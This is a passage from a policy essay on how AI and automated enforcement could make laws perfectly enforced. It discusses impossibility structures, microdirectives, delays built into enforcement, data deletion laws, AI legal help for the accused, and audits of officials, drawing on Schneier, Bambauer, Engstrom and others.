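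England offers a more encouraging case, because strict enforcement there helped to bring about reform. Prosecutions of gay men had risen by the early 1950s, and in 1954 a court jailed three prominent men, including Lord Montagu. The publicity helped to persuade the government to set up a committee, which in 1957 recommended legalisation. Parliament took another ten years to act. That effect relied on well-known defendants and a free press, and the prosecutions ruined many lives.

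Kolt worries that AI enforcement could also close off the courts and open debate. People who challenge a law might face penalties before any court hears them, and AI agents could police online conversation. The danger is greatest when the government that controls enforcement also limits speech. In a country that protects speech and lets courts suspend a penalty until they have ruled, more enforcement would give more people grounds to sue.

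### Harm that low enforcement hides

The privacy that protected gay couples also protected men who beat their wives. Reformers who wanted the state to take domestic violence seriously needed the public to see more of what happened at home. A reader of Schneier's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016) noted that slavery, child labour and abuse in marriage were once legal, and that people are less likely to criticise what the law allows.

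James Walpole's *A Future of Perfectly Efficient Traffic Law Enforcement?* (2018), published by the libertarian foundation FEE, extends John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech to actions. Walpole argues that somebody had to smoke marijuana before anyone could learn of its benefits, and somebody had to break taxi rules before Uber could exist. Mill himself defended "experiments of living", but only where they did not injure others.

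That limit matters because personal experience can mislead people about danger to others. A driver who goes 80 mph in a 65 zone nearly always arrives safely and may conclude that the limit is too low. Only crash records can show whether that is true, and undetected speeding adds little to them. Walpole fears that perfect enforcement might stop people from discovering that self-driving cars are safe at 100 mph, but engineers could find that out on a test track. A legislature would also learn more from cameras that counted speeding cars without fining anyone than from thousands of drivers who kept their experience to themselves.

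Uber also fits the argument poorly because, unlike a couple hiding from a sodomy law, it broke the rules openly and had investors, lawyers and customers who lobbied for it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, writes about "evasive entrepreneurs" who launch products without official approval. Uber did this with the cities' knowledge, although it sometimes used software to hide its cars from inspectors.

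### Is there a right to break the law?

The German legal scholar Timo Rademacher has asked whether people need a right to violate the law. Older objections to surveillance concern its effects on innocent people, and they weaken as software gets better at flagging only real offences. Critics then have to explain why offenders should sometimes escape detection.

American law has a similar gap. Fallon notes in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* that the Fourth Amendment does not protect against a technology that detects only illegal conduct. Fallon thinks procedural rules such as warrants cannot fill the gap, and wants courts to protect a small amount of law-breaking for its own sake.

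Custers argues that a citizen's right to break the law would be a contradiction, because rules would be pointless if people could choose which to obey. He would let officers decline to enforce a rule if they explain why. Thomas argues that the state has a duty to enforce its laws but should not enforce them as fully as it can.

Custers's proposal gives officers the kind of discretion that Jackson worried about in prosecutors. Written reasons would help expose some prejudice, but an American officer in 1950 could easily have justified arresting a gay couple. Legislators could not solve this by listing the laws that deserve lenient enforcement, because they could repeal those laws instead. The argument concerns laws whose faults most people have not yet recognised. Any protection would therefore have to cover places or methods of investigation, such as the home or the reading of private messages,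 and it would shelter some harmful conduct too.

### Making an offence impossible

So far the state has punished people after they broke the law, but it can also stop them from breaking it. Rich (2013), in *Should we make crime impossible?*, uses the term "impossibility structures" for devices that make it impossible to do what the law forbids, such as a system for cars that would stop a drunk person from driving.

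*Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) compares a speed bump with a module that automatically keeps a car within the speed limit. A driver can take the bump too fast and damage the car, but the module leaves the driver no choice.

Microdirectives, as the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett use the word, are instructions that a computer works out for one person in one situation. Their example is a limit of 51.2 mph for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Such instructions fall between punishment and prevention. Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, imagine people receiving them all day, including some about what they may say online. The system would record any disobedience as evidence for prosecution.

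Penney and Schneier see automated copyright notices, which order a website to remove a particular item or show that it is lawful, as an early form of automated legal order. Software can produce many of these notices by matching files, but orders covering most of daily life would require AI that could interpret the law and constant surveillance of what each person was doing.

| | Example | Can a person still disobey? | How the rule can reach a court |
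|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment afterwards | A speed camera fine | Yes, at a price | The driver contests the fine |
| Microdirective | A personal speed limit sent to the driver | Yes, but the system records it | The driver contests the charge, though the order applied to nobody else |
| Prevention | A car that cannot exceed the limit | No | Somebody sues over the device or the law requiring it |

Making a law impossible to break removes test cases, because a criminal court needs a defendant. In December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. If the bus company had installed seats that folded up when a Black passenger sat in the wrong row, Parks would have had to stand, and the police would have had nobody to arrest. People could still have sued over the seats. The case that ended bus segregation in the city was a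 civil suit by four other women, but one of them was Claudette Colvin, whom police had arrested at 15 for refusing to move.

Prevention also leaves courts no chance to excuse an offence. Custers describes a man who speeds because his wife has gone into labour. A court can cancel his fine afterwards, but if the car had kept him from speeding, no court could undo the delay.

Microdirectives would still allow test cases but make them less useful. A ruling that a 51.2 mph limit was unreasonable for one driver would settle little for a driver whose limit was 48.7. Günther adds that citizens could not put themselves in each other's position if only the state knew what orders each of them had received. He also fears that people who never have to decide whether to obey will lose the ability to judge the law. There is some evidence against this prediction, since wage earners still argue about taxes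 even though withholding makes tax on wages very hard to evade.

Americans have rejected one impossibility structure before. Most new cars of the 1974 model year would not start unless the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers were furious, and Congress banned the requirement before the end of 1974. Grant's mechanism worked quickly, but it removed a rule that would have saved lives. Strict enforcement creates pressure to repeal any law that annoys many voters, whether the law is good or bad.

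### Which laws the argument fits

Marlinspike's argument is strongest for laws against private conduct between willing adults, when the penalty is severe, the people affected are an unpopular minority and no nearby place allows the conduct. American sodomy laws met all these conditions in 1960. More than 60 countries still outlaw same-sex relations, and in many of them it is dangerous to campaign openly against the ban.

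Marijuana is a harder case. There were many users, and many had political influence, so a government that tried to punish them all might have faced a revolt at the next election. If the threat of punishment alone had made most of them stop, the ban might have lasted much longer.

For speed limits, parking and garden watering, Grant's advice is usually better. The people who break these rules can vote, the fines are small, and even careful people sometimes do so by mistake. Strict enforcement quickly shows where a rule or a road is badly designed, if officials listen. The public learns very little from undetected theft, violence, drunk driving and large-scale tax evasion, and these offences harm other people.

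Prevention deserves more suspicion than punishment even when a rule seems sensible, because emergencies happen and rules contain mistakes. Günther accepts that it would be hard to object to a device that stops drunk drivers, whose danger to others is well established. A majority can get rid of a device it hates, as American drivers did in 1974, but an unpopular minority could lose its private experience, its acts of defiance and its criminal test cases all at once.

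## Legal limits that could replace high cost

People who can no longer count on going unnoticed need some other protection, and most writers on the subject propose legal rules. These rules differ in how many crimes they would leave unsolved and in who could later remove them.

### Slowing enforcement down

Hartzog and colleagues propose a conservation principle, under which a government that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep or add human work at another. They want to conserve both inefficiency, meaning the time and money each case takes, and indeterminacy, meaning the chance that a person's judgement will change the outcome.

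They apply the principle to Modesto, where cameras recorded drivers and Officer Silva checked about 40 red-light cases a day. If that took him three hours, he spent four and a half minutes on each. If the city installed enough cameras to record 400 cases a day, checking them as carefully would take 30 hours. With only three hours, Silva would have 27 seconds per case, yet every ticket would still carry an officer's approval. A law that only requires human review would conserve very little. To conserve more, it would have to set a minimum time per case or cap the number that one officer may approve.

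With a cap of 40 checks a day, the city would send about 32 tickets instead of 320, and 288 drivers a day would run a red light without penalty. A city might accept that for red-light cameras, whose effect on crashes is doubtful. A similar cap on speed cameras would probably lead to more deaths.

In 2013 Iowa City drafted a much stricter ordinance. It barred the city from using cameras, plate readers or drones to enforce traffic laws unless an officer or parking attendant was at the scene, saw the violation and issued the ticket there. This requirement gives up all the savings from automation. Hartzog and colleagues, who cite the ordinance as an example of their principle, acknowledge that automation brings in money (Philadelphia earned $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013) and that preserving officers' discretion can also preserve their prejudices. The figures from Chicago, where cameras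 treated Black and white drivers much more equally than police did, suggest that this prejudice is a serious problem. A council can also repeal an ordinance by a simple majority, and the lost revenue gives it a reason to.

In *Desirable Inefficiency*, Ohm and Frankle collect examples of systems that engineers made slow on purpose. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, and the delay of 350 millionths of a second is enough to remove the fastest traders' advantage. An iPhone locks for 15 minutes after several wrong passcodes and for an hour after more. These delays barely inconvenience an owner who mistypes, but they keep a thief from trying every combination.

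Ohm and Frankle suggest that regulators impose delays of this kind. They call the idea "a server on Mars" because a radio signal takes at least four minutes to get there and back. A facial recognition app that took four minutes to identify a stranger would be useless to a stalker following someone down the street, but it could still sort family photographs.

That example concerns private users. A four-minute delay would barely hinder a detective with one photograph, and an agency that ran 50,000 searches at once would also have all its results in four minutes. The delay would limit mass searches only if they had to run one at a time, in which case 50,000 would take 139 days. But a detective looking for a kidnapper would need to jump the queue, and other departments would soon claim that their searches were urgent too.

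Ohm and Frankle consider it an advantage that a regulator can adjust a delay, perhaps reviewing it every six months. This is also a weakness in a safeguard against the government, because an official could cut an eight-hour delay to four seconds without repealing anything, and few people would notice. Building the delay into hardware, as Ohm and Frankle suggest, would help because outsiders could check that the equipment was still there.

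### Catching more people and punishing them less

In *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, Bambauer would let police detect far more crime if courts read the ban on "unreasonable searches and seizures" more broadly. An arrest or prison term would be an unreasonable seizure if the conduct did not deserve it, which would depend partly on how common the conduct is. If conduct is commonplace, she infers that the community does not regard it as truly wrong, and the state should use warnings or civil fines. She would keep long sentences for crimes such as murder, treason and severe sexual assault, and for repeat offenders. With much better detection, many other sentences could fall to weeks or days.

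A search would be unreasonable if police used a powerful tool for some victims and not for others. A force that investigated every daytime robbery near schools in rich areas would have to do the same near schools in poor areas. Police would also have to search the widest pool of data available, because comparing crime-scene DNA only with samples from people who have had contact with the police exposes only those people and their relatives. Police could not object that a search would catch too many people. Bambauer thinks that problem should be addressed by narrowing the criminal law.

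Penalties can fall in step with better detection. To keep the expected penalty the same, a legislature would set

new fine = old fine × old chance of a fine ÷ new chance of a fine

The table starts from a $200 fine and a 1 percent chance, and assumes a million offences a year and a cost of $5 per case.

| Chance of a fine | Fine | Fines issued | Total collected | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
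| 1% | $200 | 10,000 | $2 million | $1.95 million |
| 10% | $20 | 100,000 | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| 40% | $5 | 400,000 | $2 million | $0 |
| 100% | $2 | 1,000,000 | $2 million | −$3 million |

*Illustrative figures.*

Offenders pay $2 million in total in every row, but at full detection that total is split into small fines for everyone rather than large fines for a few. Above 40 percent detection, the agency loses money on every fine, so it has no financial reason to pursue more.

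The formula leaves out the time a recipient spends dealing with a notice. If that time is worth $20, the expected penalty rises from $2.20 at 1 percent detection to $22 at full detection. To keep the burden the same, a government would have to collect the money without any paperwork or stop well short of fining every violator.

Prison works similarly. Bambauer estimates that the authorities prosecute about 7 percent of property crimes. At that rate, if every prosecution led to ten months in prison, a thousand thefts would produce 700 months of imprisonment. Prosecuting 70 percent of thefts and imprisoning each person for one month would produce the same total, spread over 700 people instead of 70. But a conviction also makes it harder to find work and housing, and that harm does not shrink with the sentence. Ten times as many people would have a criminal record, unless the law also made records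 easier to clear.

This proposal would leave the fewest serious crimes unsolved and do the most for neighbourhoods that police have neglected. The difficulty is cutting penalties and giving police the tools at the same time. If legislators cut penalties first, Bambauer expects crime to rise and voters to demand harsh laws again. If police get the tools first, far too many people will face charges. She thinks elected politicians cannot manage both at once because they tend to swing between loosening everything and tightening everything, so she turns to the Supreme Court. She admits the plan is ambitious, "almost embarrassingly so".

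Courts also act late, because they rule on one case at a time, years after police have adopted a tool. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the robbery, and it relied on privacy, which Bambauer considers the wrong ground. Judges would also have to decide which crimes are serious, as legislatures do now. A later Court could reverse those decisions, just as *Dobbs* in 2022 ended a constitutional right to abortion after 49 years.

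### Deleting records and restricting their use

Officials cannot search records that no longer exist. Several laws already require governments to delete what their systems collect.

| Where | Records | How long the government may normally keep them |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Number-plate readers | 3 minutes |
| Maine and Virginia | Number-plate readers | 21 days |
| Minnesota | Number-plate readers | 60 days |
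| Arkansas | Number-plate readers | 150 days |
| England and Wales | DNA of people charged with a serious offence but not convicted | 3 years |
| European Union | Airline passenger records | 5 years, with identities masked after 6 months |

*Most of these laws allow longer for evidence in a particular case.*

New Hampshire's limit on how long police can keep license plate data lets them check a passing car against a list of stolen vehicles but stops them from building a history of where everyone drives. Virginia's 21-day limit, in force since July 2025, allows a short history.

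Limiting how long companies keep records can make crimes harder to solve. In *Chatrie*, police applied for Google's records 25 days after a robbery. If Google had deleted them after 21 days, the police would probably not have found Chatrie. They could have avoided this by acting before then, since federal law lets investigators order a company to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order. The loss of records would be harder to avoid when victims come forward late, as many rape victims do.

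Limits on sharing and reusing records matter because a record collected for one purpose is often useful for another. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns recorded their residents' religion for routine administration. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews. In 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 number-plate cameras around the United States for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Many of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal, and towns had bought them to catch car thieves.

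Congress restricted the sharing of tax returns in 1976, partly because Nixon had tried to use them against his opponents. The law was still in force in April 2025, but the government read one of its exceptions broadly, and the IRS agreed to help immigration officials find people's addresses. It handed over about 47,000 addresses before a federal judge halted the arrangement that November.

A legislature can also replace a maximum period for keeping records with a minimum one. In 2006 the European Union required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for at least six months. The EU's highest court struck down the requirement in 2014. France still orders companies to keep such records for a year, citing a serious threat to national security. Its government has repeatedly renewed the order since 2021.

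Unlike the other limits, deletion has an effect that repeal cannot undo, because a new government can start building up records but cannot recover what its predecessors destroyed. The weak point is private data. Virginia's limit applies to the police, while a shop or a data broker can keep its own records for years and sell them.

### Cheap help for the accused

Hartzog and colleagues warn that automating enforcement without a matching effort to help people respond leaves the accused to contest a machine's accusations in their free time. They compare this to the telephone menus that keep customers from reaching a person. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, wants governments to keep the friction that restrains their own power and remove the friction that shuts citizens out, such as dealing with officials in a foreign language. The burden of answering an accusation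 is mostly friction that shuts citizens out.

AI can reduce it. The woman in the Robodebt example could have used a model to find the averaging error and draft her reply. The same tools already help people in court. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, had used ChatGPT and another AI service to fight her eviction without a lawyer. She won her appeal and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and unpaid rent.

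Bad legal help from AI is also common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of more than 1,000 court decisions about material that AI made up, such as precedents that do not exist. A large share of them involve people without lawyers. In early 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The agency said the company had never tested whether its service did as well as a human lawyer.

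Courts and tribunals have to handle the claims people draft with AI. In 2025 a man used ChatGPT to draft a complaint to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, about losing his job. He filed about two and a half years late, and the tribunal criticised the chatbot for encouraging a hopeless case. The tribunal's president has since blamed AI for part of the rapid growth in its workload. This evidence shows that people will file more when filing takes little money or effort, but it doesn't show how often AI clears an innocent person.

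The extra work of reading replies could slow a government that accuses people automatically. Robodebt started 20,000 reviews a week. If a quarter of the people reviewed had contested the result with AI's help, and each reply had taken an officer half an hour to read, the department would have needed about 67 more full-time staff. An agency that made fewer mistakes would presumably receive fewer replies, so the extra work would fall mostly on careless agencies. Stigler's proposal to charge an agency for the defence costs of innocent people would add to their burden.

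Guilty people can appeal as well. If every speeding driver contested every ticket, the city might drop most of them, and drivers would learn that they could ignore the speed limit. Agencies could also remove this check on enforcement without a vote in the legislature, by answering appeals with software or by allowing only a few days to reply, as Michigan did. A right to have a person read the appeal would prevent agencies from leaving the answers to software, but it would use up the staff time that automation had saved.

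### Automatic checks on officials

Enforcement tools also record how people use them. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, searched Flock's cameras for his former girlfriend and her new partner more than 200 times, and the system logged every search. A simple program without AI could flag any plate that one officer looks up ten times without a case number. A language model could also read the reasons officers type in and flag those that make no sense.

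Stops are harder to check, because a fair test needs to count the people the officer let go. In *Whren*, the Supreme Court thought a claim of biased traffic stops was unworkable. Bambauer believes such a claim is now workable, because location data from police cars and other vehicles could show how many illegal turns officers see and which of those drivers they stop.

Chicago's figures suggest how much data an audit needs. On roads where half the drivers are Black, about 70 percent of the drivers police stop are Black. If an officer stopped 20 drivers there at random, 14 or more would be Black about 6 percent of the time, so an audit that found 14 in 20 would be weak evidence of bias. With 200 random stops, the share would almost never reach 70 percent. An audit of a whole department could therefore detect bias quickly, while an audit of one officer might take months. Either audit would also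 have to establish that the drivers police stopped and those they ignored were behaving alike.

Agencies that regulate businesses or collect taxes have stronger protection from such claims. Engstrom traces it to *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Opponents of the death penalty wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against prisons that used unapproved drugs for executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts could not review its refusal. Later decisions extended this protection to nearly all choices about whom an agency pursues. One reason was that when hundreds of employees make separate choices, there is no single decision for a judge to examine. An algorithm that ranks everyone gives judges a single decision to examine. If courts accepted that argument, automation would make selective enforcement easier to challenge than when people did the selecting, but judges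 would still be reluctant to tell agencies how to spend their budgets.

Reviewing officials' actions afterward leaves few additional crimes unsolved, although officers who fear being flagged by a statistical check may make fewer justified stops. The larger problem is that the government usually controls the data. In December 2023 the Justice Department opened a database of misconduct by federal law enforcement officers. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the order that had created it, and the department shut it down. Copies of the logs held by a court or an independent inspector would be harder to remove.

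### Are the fears overdrawn?

Engstrom thinks critics exaggerate both the novelty of automated government and the law's power to control it. In 1963 an Ohio newspaper told tax cheats, "That Robot Will Getcha", referring to an IRS computer that read data from magnetic tape. Congress held anxious hearings about automation in the 1960s, and again when agencies began using computers to pick out suspects. Defenders of this practice replied that officials' earlier profiles had relied largely on stereotypes.

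Engstrom wants people to compare software with the officials it would replace. Some American disability judges approve 10 percent of claims and others approve 90 percent. The Social Security Administration has built software that checks their draft decisions for errors. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, but hides the score from the caseworkers who visit the family so that it does not influence what they see.

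He doubts that legislatures will pass broad new rules, partly because the subject is hard to define. A New York City task force spent weeks trying to decide whether Excel spreadsheets counted. A narrow definition would miss crude systems like Robodebt, and a wide one would cover most of what a modern government does. Strict rules for AI alone could also lead agencies to return to guesswork. Publishing details of how an agency picks its targets would help people evade enforcement.

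He would adapt existing law instead. American agencies must publish important rules in draft and respond to public comments. If software dictates what staff decide, courts could treat the software as one of these rules. Software that staff could freely overrule would fall outside the requirement, which gives agencies a reason to keep a human nominally in charge.

Engstrom's argument is strong where the government has to make a decision anyway. Somebody must rule on each disability claim, and a tool that makes those rulings more consistent is an improvement. His argument is weaker for offences that the authorities used to leave alone, because there the software creates more decisions. A camera network that correctly fined every driver for every lapse would meet his standards of accuracy and equal treatment, but the law would be much stricter in practice than before.

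### How easily each kind of limit can fail

The high cost of enforcement protected people without anyone having to argue for it. It limited even secret programmes and agencies that ignored the law, since an illegal stakeout needed as many agents as a legal one. A legal limit works only if somebody finds out it was broken and can take the case to a court that will act. For the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, that took about 12 years.

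Legal limits can be more precise than high cost, which protected people whether or not they had harmed anyone. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule would have required a warrant for cheap tracking, so a judge could have allowed it for a kidnapping but not for loitering. Legislators can allow facial recognition to investigate murders but not unpaid fines. They can also regulate incentives or methods. California banned paying camera contractors by the ticket, China required officials to check camera records, and the EU restricted predictions about individuals.

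All of these rules depend on continued political support, which is weakest after an attack or during an epidemic. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one section of the act to justify collecting the phone records in bulk. Rules built into the technology, such as requiring AI agents to refuse illegal orders, would have the same weakness, because an agent that follows the law would also follow the amended law.

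An emergency could also overcome the limit that high cost imposed, since frightened legislatures vote for more money as well as looser laws. But even with the money, the FBI would have needed years to recruit and train enough agents to follow thousands of people around the clock. With cameras, records and software already in place, officials could start the surveillance on the day the law changed.
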